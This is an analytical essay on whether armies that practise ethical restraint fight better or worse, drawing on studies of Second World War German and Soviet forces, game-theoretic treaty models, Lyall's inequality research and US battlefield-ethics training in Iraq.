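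Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) studied battles in all conventional wars from 1939 to 2011 and found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender if others had recently done so, either in their own army or in another army fighting the same opponent. They argue that a soldier will stand his ground only if he expects his comrades to do the same, and recent surrenders make him doubt that they will. Part of the pattern may arise because neighbouring units face the same hopeless situation.

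If surrender does spread, a good reputation could lead more units to give up than it persuades directly. For example, if it persuades ten units and each surrender leads to an average of 0.5 more, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20 units. The spread also means that two armies with equally good reputations can take very different numbers of prisoners, depending on whether the first few units give up.

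### The German order to shoot commissars

On 6 June 1941, 16 days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured commissars "on principle". Commissars were the Communist Party's political officers in the Red Army. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that 85% of German units carried out the order and that they killed at least 10,000 commissars.

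Some officers refused on moral grounds to carry out the order to shoot captured Soviet political commissars, while others objected that killing captives made the Red Army fight harder. In September 1941, according to Fandom's volunteer-written military encyclopedia, several commanders asked for the order to be softened so that more Soviet soldiers would surrender, but Hitler refused. He gave way the following spring. USHMM dates the decision to May 1942 and reports that field commanders had urged it because resistance became much stronger once Soviet soldiers learned about the shootings. German History in Documents and Images' *Directives for the Treatment of Political Commissars* dates it to 6 March and also links it to opposition from some commanders.

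This testimony is striking because it comes from the army that was doing the killing. Most of these units had obeyed the order, so squeamishness does not explain all the complaints. But officers who objected on moral grounds might have given military reasons because they knew Hitler cared only about military arguments. The commanders also could not separate the order's effect from everything else that was stiffening Soviet resistance. Stalin had threatened severe punishment for officers who surrendered, and the Germans were letting ordinary prisoners die. More than 2 million Soviet prisoners died in the first eight months of the war, so the killing of 10,000 commissars may have added little to an ordinary soldier's fear of captivity.

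For that many prisoners to die, the Germans must have captured well over 2 million men in those months, so bad treatment did not prevent mass surrender early in the war. Many of these men had little choice, because German forces had surrounded them and they were running out of ammunition and food. Others probably did not yet know how the Germans treated prisoners. Bad treatment may have mattered more later, when Soviet soldiers knew about it and more of them had a realistic alternative to surrender.

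The repeal was not much of a test either. German History in Documents and Images concludes that it changed nothing about how Germany fought the war in the east, so Soviet soldiers had little reason to think that captivity had become safe. The episode is good evidence that experienced commanders believed killing prisoners made enemy soldiers less willing to surrender. It does not show how many more would have surrendered otherwise, or that the effect was large compared with the German army's considerable fighting power.

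### Treaties and retaliation

Armies may also spare enemy prisoners to protect their own. Under *reciprocity*, each side shows restraint as long as the other does and retaliates in kind against violations. If reciprocity works, the law of war need not put either side at a disadvantage, because both give up the same methods.

Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) studied compliance with the law of war in the twentieth century. States kept the rules better when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Joint ratification also strengthened reciprocity. According to Chilton's review of the book, states that had both ratified were more likely to answer violations with violations of their own.

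*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) seems to contradict this. The study covered all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states. The result was the same when both sides had signed and when the signatory was a democracy. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when they had expansive war aims.

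Both findings can be true, because the two studies covered different topics and measured different things. Morrow looked at nine topics, and the treaties worked much better for some than for others. In a draft introduction to his book, published with the programme of the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* at New York University, he wrote that states had generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on targeting civilians had generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners had a mixed record. Valentino and colleagues studied only the targeting of civilians, the topic with the worst record. They also counted deaths, whereas Morrow rated compliance. One extermination campaign or firebombing can outweigh many small acts of restraint in a count of deaths.

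The threat of retaliation may also protect civilians less well than prisoners. In most wars each army holds some of the other's soldiers, so either can punish abuse directly. But a state with no bombers and no troops on enemy soil can do little to retaliate against the enemy's civilians. And if joint ratification increases both restraint and retaliation, the number of deaths may change little.

Morrow's explanation for Germany's treatment of prisoners, as Chilton summarizes it, is that Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and expected each other to keep them, while the Soviet Union had not ratified them and showed little willingness to comply. This may explain Germany's restraint in the west, but it is a poor explanation of the killing in the east. The order to shoot commissars came before the invasion, so it was not a response to the Red Army's treatment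 of German prisoners. Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as inferior and wanted their land, and Wallace identified the hope of conquest as one cause of abuse.

Edele's *Take (No) Prisoners!* describes how Soviet forces also killed captured Germans from the start of the war. Belanger reports that they shot 165 German prisoners on one day in the second week. Neither side could then gain much by sparing prisoners in the hope that the other would do the same, but either could still have gained by persuading enemy soldiers that surrender was safe.

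Japan tried to use prisoners to stop American bombing. A 1942 law allowed the execution of captured airmen, and a Japanese colonel later testified that it was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. No such movement arose, and the bombing became far heavier. An American raid destroyed 22% of the buildings in Fukuoka, and officers there later beheaded 17 airmen on the day Japan announced its surrender, when the killings could no longer deter anyone.

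### How expectations can change behaviour

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) shows mathematically how signing a treaty could change behavior in wartime, even with no police force to enforce it. In the simplest model, each soldier meets one enemy soldier, and both decide whether to keep a rule or break it. If both keep it, each gets 0, and if both break it, each gets −1. If only one breaks it, that soldier gets T − t, where T is the temptation to break the rule and t is the soldier's own reluctance, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the army. The victim gets V, a negative number.

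If a soldier expects a share p of the enemy to break the rule, his average results are:

keeping the rule: p × V

breaking the rule: (1 − p) × (T − t) − p

When T = 0.1 and V = −1.2, there is little to gain from breaking the rule, but being a victim is slightly worse than a fight in which both sides break it. If soldiers on both sides expect 13% of the enemy to break the rule, only the least reluctant 13% of them gain by breaking it, and the expectation comes true. Expectations of 77% and 100% also come true. The soldiers have the same preferences in all three cases, so the difference in their behavior comes only from their beliefs about the enemy.

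A ratified treaty can make the most peaceful of these outcomes more likely by giving each side a better idea of what to expect. This works best if some states refuse to sign, because signing is then evidence of a state's intentions. Almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and Chilton doubts that ratification is still a good guide to how a state will behave.

In Morrow's model, compliance also depends on governments being able to control their troops. He assumes that a government loses the use of soldiers it arrests for war crimes and has to spend resources to detect them. If detection takes too many resources, the government does not try. This is one reason to expect better compliance with a ban on chemical weapons, which soldiers seldom use without orders, than with a ban on looting or on shooting soldiers who have just surrendered.

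### When one-sided restraint pays

An army may have to decide whether to keep a rule that its enemy is breaking. In another of Morrow's models, two governments fight a series of battles, and each can order violations that raise its chance of winning the next one. A government does so if:

value of its position after a win − value of its position after a loss > d / r

Here d is how much the government loses by committing violations, such as support abroad, and r is how much they improve its chance of winning a battle. The government is more tempted to commit violations when they bring a larger military advantage, when it loses less by committing them, and when it is close to victory.

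Morrow assumes that r is always positive. The argument about surrender implies that r can be zero or negative for killing prisoners, because the killings make other enemy soldiers fight harder. If that is right, an army should spare prisoners even if the enemy kills every prisoner it takes. The German commanders who complained about the commissar order made this argument, though the Red Army was killing German prisoners at the time.

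For some other rules, r is plainly positive. International law required states to declare war before attacking, but Egypt attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973. Within 18 hours it had sent 90,000 troops and 850 tanks across the Suez Canal, and Israel had lost 187 of its 290 front-line tanks. Egypt did not win the war, but declaring it first is unlikely to have helped the initial attack. Observing a truce can similarly put a state at a disadvantage, because it gives a dishonest enemy time to regroup. Armistices are the only topic where all 12 of Belanger's estimates suggest that behaving better than the enemy led to worse results, although he had only 71 records on armistices, and none showed total disregard for the rules.

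A rule may be worth keeping even if the enemy exploits it. In Morrow's battlefield model, when T = 0.3 and V = −0.2, being a victim is unpleasant but much less bad than a fight in which both sides break the rule. If one army always keeps the rule, 30% of the other army's soldiers will break it. Yet even the least scrupulous soldier in the restrained army does better on average by keeping the rule (−0.06) than by breaking it (−0.09), because breaking it would sometimes lead to a fight in which both sides do. Morrow suggests that chemical weapons may be like this, since soldiers may prefer a small risk of a gas attack to a battlefield where both sides use gas all the time.

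The restrained army in this example still does worse than its enemy, which matters if the war is close. It would do even better if the enemy kept the rule too, and a credible threat of retaliation might persuade it to. But the threat has to be against people who can change the enemy's conduct. Shooting prisoners punishes men who no longer control that conduct, and gives their comrades a reason not to surrender.

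## The German and Soviet armies in the Second World War

The German army of the Second World War is the hardest case for the view that ethical armies fight better. It took part in the murder of Jews, let millions of prisoners starve and burned villages across eastern Europe, yet many military historians rate it the most effective ground force of the war. Its record therefore tests whether an army needs restraint towards outsiders to fight well. The Soviet army, which did most to defeat it, enforced discipline partly by shooting its own soldiers, which raises the separate question of whether fear can replace willingness to fight.

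### How good was the German army?

The best-known figures come from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who compared German forces with British and American ones in several dozen engagements in Italy and north-west Europe. In *A Genius for War* (1977), he concluded that German ground soldiers, man for man, inflicted casualties at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered, whether they were attacking or defending and whether they won or lost.

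The measure can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 Germans fight 20,000 Americans, and the Germans lose 400 men and the Americans 300. Every 100 Germans have then inflicted 3 casualties and every 100 Americans have inflicted 2. The Germans score 50% higher, although they lost more men and may have lost the battle. When Dupuy adjusted for terrain, weapons, air support and the advantage of defending, the German advantage over British and American soldiers shrank to about 20%. He estimated a larger advantage over the Red Army, but from poorer records.

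The historian Martin van Creveld used Dupuy's figures in *Fighting Power* (1982), so his book does not independently confirm them. His main contribution was to explain the gap by comparing how the German and American armies chose officers, replaced casualties and gave orders.

John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, objected in the journal *Military Affairs* (1986) that too many of the engagements Dupuy studied matched elite German armoured divisions against ordinary American ones, and that too many of Dupuy's adjustments rested on his own judgement. Dupuy defended his results in the same journal. Peter Mansoor, in *The GI Offensive in Europe* (1999), argued that American divisions improved quickly and that their army could keep them supplied and up to strength. Casualty rates don't measure how well an army does this, and van Creveld himself accepted that the Germans had neglected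 supply.

The German army probably had an advantage per man for much of the war, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. It was also limited to battlefield performance, since Germany lost the war.

### Comrades, ideology or training

*Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of a book by Jason Lyall, describes a long dispute about whether soldiers fight mainly for their comrades or for an ideology. Much of it concerns the German army.

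The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948) that loyalty to comrades kept German soldiers fighting. They relied mainly on interrogations of German prisoners taken in the west. Most of these men had fought on as long as their squad or platoon held together and gave them food, affection and respect. Few talked about politics, and deserters were often men who had never fitted into their group. But Shils and Janowitz thought that a hard core of convinced Nazis, perhaps 10% to 15% of the men, had strengthened the resolve of the rest.

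Omer Bartov replied in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that comradeship could not explain why German soldiers kept fighting on the eastern front, where most of the army served. Germany lost more than 800,000 men killed, wounded or missing there by the end of 1941, mostly from the infantry, so groups of old comrades did not survive long. In Bartov's view, Nazi ideology and what he called the perversion of discipline held the army together instead. Courts punished soldiers harshly for desertion or cowardice, but a decree of May 1941 ended the duty to prosecute them for crimes against Soviet civilians. This let soldiers take out on civilians the anger they dared not direct at their officers.

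*Soldiers into Nazis?* (Rutherford, 2007), a later study of German infantry in north-west Russia, challenged the view that ideology drove the army. In a subsequent book, Rutherford argued that these divisions treated civilians better or worse depending on what their commanders considered militarily necessary.

Van Creveld gave more weight to training and organization. German commanders told subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how, so a sergeant could act when his officer was dead or the plan had failed. The army trained its leaders for this, sent replacements to the front in groups, and tried to put recruits from the same region together. This explanation is compatible with Shils and Janowitz's, because these practices help create the small groups they described.

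Bartov's explanation fits the eastern front better than it fits Dupuy's evidence. Dupuy's best data come from Italy and France, where the Germans mostly followed the rules on treating British and American prisoners, although they massacred civilians there too. The German army also beat France in 1940, before the decree. Dupuy also rated the Germans highly in the First World War, when there was no Nazi ideology and the army executed only 48 of its own men. So the German advantage probably did not depend on officially permitted brutality, though brutality and fear may have kept the eastern army together in the later years.

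### Did the brutality help?

The German army gained some military benefits from brutality. Its supply lines could not feed it deep inside the Soviet Union, so it took food from people who then starved. Soldiers who knew what their side had done had good reason to fear Soviet captivity, and many kept fighting after the war was plainly lost.

But German commanders did not think a licence to commit crimes was good for their troops. Eleven days after the decree of May 1941, the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, issued a supplement. Out of concern for discipline rather than for the victims, he told officers to prevent arbitrary excesses so that the men would not run wild.

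The brutality also drove away people who might have supported Germany. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes how people in the lands that the Soviet Union had annexed in 1939 and 1940 welcomed the Germans with bread and salt. Red Army soldiers from these regions went home, and some from older Soviet territory deserted too, saying that the Bolsheviks had "sucked our blood for twenty-five years". Germany could have offered such people land and self-government, but its leaders wanted the land for German settlers. Germany still recruited hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens as labourers and soldiers. Many of them were prisoners who volunteered to escape starvation, so the brutality also produced some recruits.

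The deaths of prisoners also deprived Germany of workers, and it was soon so short of labour that it deported millions of civilians to its farms and factories. Fear of captivity also helped the partisans, the irregular fighters behind German lines. Exeler writes in *Assessing Soviet Military Justice* that hundreds of thousands of Red Army soldiers ended up behind the front in 1941, and that some hid in forests and villages. A man who expected to starve in a German camp had little to lose by joining the partisans. In June 1944, just before the Soviet offensive that destroyed Germany's Army Group Centre, partisans set off roughly 10,000 explosive charges on the railways behind it.

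Historians disagree about how much damage the partisans did, and Soviet accounts exaggerated it. German commanders said the order to shoot commissars had also hardened Soviet resistance. None of this shows that Germany lost the war because of its brutality, since the Allies had far more people, factories and oil. The war is also hard to imagine without the brutality, because Germany invaded partly to take land from the people who lived on it. Brutality towards outsiders probably contributed little to the army's skill and did serious but unmeasured harm to its chances of winning.

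### How many of their own soldiers the armies shot

Euromaidan Press's *Soviet soldiers who were shot by their own people recalled* reports a comparison that a Russian colonel general published in a law journal in 1995.

| Country | Own soldiers executed in the war |
|---|---|
| Britain | 40 |
| France | 102 |
| United States | 146 |
| Germany | 7,810 |
| Soviet Union | at least 157,593 |

The German figure is almost certainly too low. Bartov gives 13,000 to 15,000 executions, but other historians put the total at about 20,000, which would be roughly one soldier in 900. The Soviet figure is about one in 220 of the 34 million people who served. By contrast, nearly all American executions punished murder or rape, and only one American soldier was shot for desertion. Executing a soldier for murdering a civilian enforces an ethical constraint, while executing him for running away is coercive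 discipline.

The Euromaidan Press article *Soviets executed three times as many Red Army soldiers as Nazis executed German ones* says that Soviet tribunals executed 217,000 people. But it describes the people they convicted as "Soviet citizens", so the total may include civilians. Its headline's three-to-one ratio also doesn't fit the usual German estimates.

The 157,593 in the table covers everyone shot by any Soviet authority during the whole war. Some accounts say that Soviet *blocking detachments*, units posted behind the front to stop soldiers from retreating, killed 158,000 men between 1942 and 1944, which seems to be a misreading of this figure. Exeler describes how other authorities carried out many of the shootings. In July 1941, a military tribunal in the Belarusian city of Homel' worked day and night trying men found without identity papers. If it judged them deserters, the secret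 police (the NKVD) drove them to a forest and shot them beside pits dug in advance.

The blocking detachments mostly sent soldiers back to fight. According to an NKVD report from October 1942, they had stopped 140,755 men in the previous two and a half months. They shot 1,189 of them, less than 1%, and returned 131,094 to their units. Most of the remaining men were arrested or sent to penal units, which fought in the most dangerous places.

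### What coercion did to Soviet divisions

Historians disagree about whether such threats kept the Red Army fighting. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2023, an early draft) quotes Roger Reese's view that fear does not explain why most soldiers complied. It also quotes Alexander Statiev's finding that veterans almost unanimously thought the threat of penal units had strengthened discipline.

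The final version, Lyall and Zhukov (2025), tests this with records of 1,048 Soviet divisions. For each month of the war, they counted how many NKVD officers each division had to find and punish disloyal soldiers. The average was ten, and each officer could command about 100 ordinary soldiers in a blocking company. They compared changes in the number of officers with changes in the division's losses, controlling for average differences between divisions, battles and months.

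Doubling the number of officers was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of troops reported missing and a rise of 0.52 points in the share killed. In an average division, that meant about two fewer missing and three more dead each month. The share who received medals for bravery fell by 0.34 points.

Lyall and Zhukov argue that fear makes soldiers more alike. Reluctant men stay and fight, and some of them die, while keen men do only what their orders require because any unusual behaviour might be punished.

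The NKVD sent more officers to units where it expected men to flee, which would tend to hide any success they had in preventing it. It also sent more to infantry and other units in close contact with the enemy, where more men would have died anyway. The comparison accounts for permanent differences between divisions, but a division about to enter unusually hard fighting might have received more officers first. Lyall and Zhukov warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

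They also compared two similar divisions that defended Leningrad side by side in September and October 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one.

| October 1941, share of personnel records | 168th Division | 90th Division |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Taken prisoner | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Medal for bravery | 1.8% | 5% |

Blocking detachments stopped groups of men from the 168th Division on the road to Leningrad and sent them back. The division's general ordered attacks without artillery preparation, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought a bombardment necessary. The division lost heavily but slowed the German advance, and a German prisoner called it a "frightful division". The 90th disintegrated as men changed into civilian clothes and slipped away, and by 10 October its commander reported only 600 soldiers fit for duty.

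For a government trying to hold a city, the 168th was clearly the better division. The medals do not show much, because many men of the 90th earned theirs while fighting their way out of encirclement. But the 90th lost three commanders in three months, and its soldiers complained that nobody was leading them, so some of the apparent effect of coercion may come from having officers at all. The comparison is also between more and less fear, not between coercive and normative discipline, so it does not show how well men would have fought if they had trusted their commanders and believed in the war.

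Lyall and Zhukov then looked at 526 battles from 1939 to 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer men missing but more killed and wounded, and their casualties were higher relative to the enemy's. States that used blocking detachments won 27.8% of their wars and lost 42%, while other states won 37.3% and lost 30%. This gap probably overstates the harm blocking detachments do, because losing armies may turn to them out of desperation, as losing states turn to attacks on civilians.

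### Fear learned before the war

Soviet soldiers had reason to fear their government before they joined the army. Under Stalin, who ruled from 1927 to 1953, the state convicted 3.8 million people of "counter-revolutionary" crimes, mostly in the 1930s. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022) examines how this repression affected the way soldiers later fought.

Their model gives each soldier a natural willingness to fight, *w*. Repression, *r*, lowers it by *αr*, because people dislike fighting for a state that has terrorized them. But repression also teaches them that the state punishes disobedience, so a soldier who makes less effort than his orders demand, *D*, expects a penalty that grows with *δr*. The soldier balances the two pressures. If he would otherwise fall short of his orders, his effort is:

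effort = (w − αr + δrD) / (1 + δr)

If a soldier would still do more than his orders demand after repression has lowered his willingness, the penalty doesn't affect his effort, which is *w − αr*.

Suppose orders demand an effort of 10, and α, δ and r all equal 1.

| Invented figures | Effort without repression | Effort with repression |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant soldier (w = 2) | 2 | 5.5 |
| Average soldier (w = 6) | 6 | 7.5 |
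| Keen soldier (w = 12) | 12 | 11 |

Average effort rises from about 6.7 to 8, but the keenest soldier does less. This helps an army of mostly reluctant soldiers and hurts an army of mostly keen ones.

To test the model, Rozenas and colleagues linked the records of more than 11 million soldiers born in Russia to police files on about 2 million arrests. They counted the arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace and compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square. Stalin's police had to fill quotas and often did not care whom they arrested, so chance may explain much of the difference in arrests between neighbouring villages. In a second test, the researchers compared places on either side of borders between regions with unusually harsh police and regions with milder police.

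The table shows the estimated effect of 32 arrests near a soldier's birthplace, compared with none.

| Outcome | Average | Same-square comparison | Border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | up 1.8 points | up 6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | down 0.4 points | down 1.8 points |
| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | down 0.7 points | down 3.1 points |

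The result for flight is the weakest and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in both comparisons. It also depends on treating missing and captured men as unwilling to fight. Soviet officers reported most captured men as missing, but a soldier whose army is surrounded may have no choice about surrendering. Places with more arrests were often bigger, though the results held when the researchers matched places of similar size.

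Another possibility is that officers sent men from suspect places to die and denied them medals. Rozenas and colleagues found no sign that these men served in units under heavier fire, and unit commanders' files did not record how many people the police had arrested near a soldier's home. But they can't rule out discrimination completely. The published version, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024), likewise concludes that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative, and that it increased the war's human toll.

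Repression did not necessarily make the Red Army worse. Rozenas and colleagues also built an index of how closely a unit's record resembled those of units that took part in successful battles. Units with more soldiers from heavily repressed places scored slightly higher on average, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the index partly reflects casualties, because units that gained ground tended to have more men killed or wounded.

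Comparing soldiers within one army also misses harm that repression did to the whole army. Stalin's police had purged the officer corps before the war, which Rozenas and colleagues list among the causes of the disasters of 1941. A soldier from a village with no arrests served under the same frightened or inexperienced generals as everyone else.

### Unequal armies since 1800

Lyall's book *Divided Armies* (2020) argues more broadly that states fight worse when they mistreat their own people. He studied 250 conventional wars, fought between regular armies, from 1800 to 2011. In *Q&A with Members*, Mendez-Beck and Leaver asked him why unequal armies should fight badly. He said that soldiers from mistreated groups do not expect the state to reward their sacrifice, that groups in the army stop trusting each other and sharing information, and that mistreated soldiers become better at organizing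 an escape together.

Strange Matters' *Why Racists Lose Wars* explains how the book's two indexes work. Lyall gives each ethnic group in an army a score of 0 if the state treats it equally, 0.5 if the state discriminates against it and 1 if the state represses it collectively. The army's inequality is the average over its soldiers. If 60% come from groups with equal treatment, 30% from groups facing discrimination and 10% from repressed groups, the score is:

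0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25

An army's performance index starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each of four failures: suffering more deaths than it inflicts, losing more than 10% of its soldiers to desertion, losing more than 10% to defection (joining the enemy), and using blocking detachments.

Unequal armies did much worse than equal ones. Revkin (2022) reports in *The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness* that armies with extreme inequality had a predicted 75% chance of an unfavourable casualty ratio and mass desertion. The political scientist Alexander Downes writes in his roundtable review that about a quarter of the most equal armies had an unfavourable casualty ratio and just over a fifth suffered mass desertion.

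Kokand, a Central Asian state with a score of 0.7, is one of the most extreme cases. Its ruler had massacred 25,000 Kirghiz in 1853, and Kirghiz made up about 30% of its army. In 1865, fewer than 2,000 Russians stormed its city of Tashkent against 30,000 defenders and lost 25 men. Kokand's small arms were similar to the Russians' and its artillery was better, but many of its soldiers did not want to fight for it.

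The reviewers in the roundtable admired the book but raised several objections:

- Michael Horowitz argued that desertion and blocking detachments are causes of poor combat results, so they should not be part of the measure of performance. Lyall replied that casualties and desertion feed each other, which is why he combined them.
- Yuri Zhukov and Kristen Harkness objected that Lyall scored each army without considering its enemy's inequality. Lyall went back to his case studies and found that the more unequal side had done worse in all but one.
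- Harkness also doubted one of his main examples, the Mahdist state in Sudan. Its score rose from 0.01 in its first war to about 0.68 in its second, and its army collapsed. But in the first war it fought mostly Egyptians and in the second a large British force, and British troops had beaten it easily even when it was equal. Lyall answered that the earlier army had not deserted in large numbers, even against the British.
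- Downes suggested that rulers who feel threatened may both repress other groups and field weak armies. Lyall thinks that repression creates such threats at least as often as it responds to them.

Horowitz's objection matters most for the question of coercion. Lyall counts blocking detachments as a failure, so his index can't be used to test whether they help an army win. The Red Army took Berlin, but it would score no more than 0.5 because it used blocking detachments and lost more men than the Germans did. The casualty ratios and desertions are harder to dismiss. They support the claim that mistreating the groups an army recruits from makes it fight worse, although they don't come from a natural experiment.

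The inequality index measures fairness inside the army, not restraint towards enemies or foreign civilians. Downes points out that in 1940 the German army scored 0.075 and the French army 0.04, both among the most equal in the data. Germany had barred Jews from active service in 1935, so the people it persecuted most hardly counted in its score. Lyall acknowledges that his method underestimates the harm of inequality when rulers keep mistrusted groups out of the army. But a state can also avoid much of that harm by recruiting few of its victims. The German army did this at first, and its soldiers could trust one another while they took part in mass murder.

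## Ethics training and tolerated crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan

The German army's example shows that an army can fight well without restraint towards outsiders, but not whether soldiers who have learned restraint fight any worse, or whether armies can teach it. American research from Iraq and Afghanistan suggests that armies can teach restraint, at least to some extent. The studies covered soldiers' attitudes and their treatment of civilians but didn't measure combat performance, so any conclusion about how training affects their fighting has to be indirect.

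### What American troops in Iraq said

In 2006 the American commander in Iraq, General George Casey, asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics, according to *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. The Army was already sending teams to Iraq to study soldiers' mental health, and the fourth, MHAT IV, added questions about the treatment of civilians. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*).

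JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Human Rights First noted that 17% of each group favoured treating all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10% admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

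Soldiers could choose a neutral answer, so not all of those who did not agree that civilians deserved respect disagreed. According to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, the team also chose units that had seen the most combat, so troops in Iraq as a whole may have held milder views. But some soldiers probably kept quiet about what they had done.

### Combat and anger

Soldiers who had seen heavy combat, were very angry or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated civilians. These groups overlap, because heavy combat can make people both angry and ill. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues tried to separate the factors statistically in *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013). On a common scale, aggression had the strongest link with misconduct (0.30), followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14)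 and fighting (0.13). Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had almost no link (0.04).

Armies want their soldiers to be aggressive, so ethics training could have a military drawback. If it reduced misconduct by making soldiers less aggressive, they might also fight less hard. Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?* points out that anger can energize people and may improve their performance in the right circumstances. But anger is also associated with taking more risks, and a reckless soldier can get his comrades killed.

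Because abuse is linked to combat, simple comparisons between units are also misleading. The units that fight most will tend to kill the most enemy fighters and abuse civilians the most, even if the abuse does not help them fight.

### A 90-minute course

MHAT IV recommended better ethics training, but by mid-2007 the Army still had no systematic programme, and a new survey found about as much misconduct as before. The general commanding a division in central Iraq then ordered an ethics course for all his troops. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) examined the results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

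Soldiers had complained about slide presentations, so the course used film clips. A clip from *Platoon* shows American troops searching a Vietnamese village just after a fight, and one from *Black Hawk Down* shows a soldier who has to decide whether a child is an enemy fighter. Senior leaders discussed the clips with the leaders directly below them, who did the same with their subordinates, until every soldier had heard from his immediate superior how to behave. The leaders followed a script but related it to what their unit was facing. They also taught soldiers to recognize early signs of trouble, such as cursing, pointless destruction and killing animals. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes.

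The first survey covered 397 soldiers three or four months into a 15-month deployment. The second covered 421 soldiers from the same brigade, three or four months after the training.

| Soldiers who said they... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
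| hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All these changes are statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking. Soldiers also said their units bent or ignored the rules of engagement slightly less often, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Even after the course, more than a third of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

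The study had no control group, since the whole division took the course. If the general had trained one brigade a few months before another, the researchers could have compared them. They argue that conduct would have become worse without the course, because soldiers in the wider 2007 survey reported more misconduct the longer they had been in Iraq. But the survey seems to have asked about the whole deployment so far, which weakens the argument, because a soldier who has been in Iraq for ten months has had more time to misbehave than one who has been there for three.

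The brigade may also have been fighting less by the time of the second survey. Both surveys asked about combat since the start of the deployment, and the share of soldiers who had come under attack or ambush rose only from 50% to 51%. If the fighting had continued at its early rate, the second figure would probably have been much higher. Combat was the best predictor of mistreating civilians, with an extra ten points on a 45-point scale of combat experience roughly doubling the odds. The second survey asked only about misconduct in the previous three months, so a quiet spell could have reduced the misconduct soldiers reported, even without any training.

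Soldiers' increased willingness to report each other is harder to explain by a quiet spell. But their commanders had recently told them to do so, and some may have given the expected answer even though the survey was anonymous. The course probably changed what soldiers thought their leaders wanted, but its effect on their behaviour is less certain.

The share of soldiers who had been in danger and unable to respond was lower in the second survey, at 23% compared with 30% in the first. This doesn't support critics who worry that restraint makes soldiers hesitate under threat, but it is weak evidence because the question covered months before the training as well as after it.

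A 90-minute course takes little of an army's time. The Marine Corps went further and increased recruits' instruction in its core values from 14 hours to 41.5, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Recruits could have spent the extra hours on shooting or first aid, so it matters more whether the longer programme works. The department did not report whether it had improved conduct.

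### Officers and their units

Longer training seems to change attitudes more. Andrew Bell, a researcher at the ICRC, surveyed 1,126 trainee officers at the beginning or end of three US Army programmes. The US Military Academy at West Point takes four years and devotes many hours to the law of war and ethics. The Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students part-time at civilian universities, and the three-month Officer Candidate School teach the same principles much less intensively.

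Bell asked, for example, whether trainees would risk the safety of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in all three programmes were undecided or put their unit first. Those finishing at West Point leaned towards protecting civilians, but those finishing the other two programmes, which were less intensive, answered much as the beginners did. Those two programmes did have some effect when trainees had to choose between civilians and a military objective, with no danger to the unit. Civilian students' answers did not change between the beginning and end of university, so the West Point result is probably not just due to growing older.

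This is fairly good evidence that West Point changes its cadets, but it doesn't show that lessons in the law of war cause the change. Cadets also spend four years among officers and other cadets, and some of those least suited to the academy's values may leave before the second survey.

Critics of ethical constraint fear that officers will accept more danger to their units to spare civilians. Whether this makes a unit less capable depends on the war. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgent attacks rose after the coalition killed civilians, so sparing civilians may have offset some of the added danger by preventing later attacks.

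Bell also asked veterans about the officers who had led them in Iraq and Afghanistan. West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers. They also seemed to put more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but the sample was too small for these two results to be statistically significant. Although they had more training in restraint, they were no stricter than other officers about rules unrelated to the law of war. This counts somewhat against the official American view that restraint and general discipline are the same thing.

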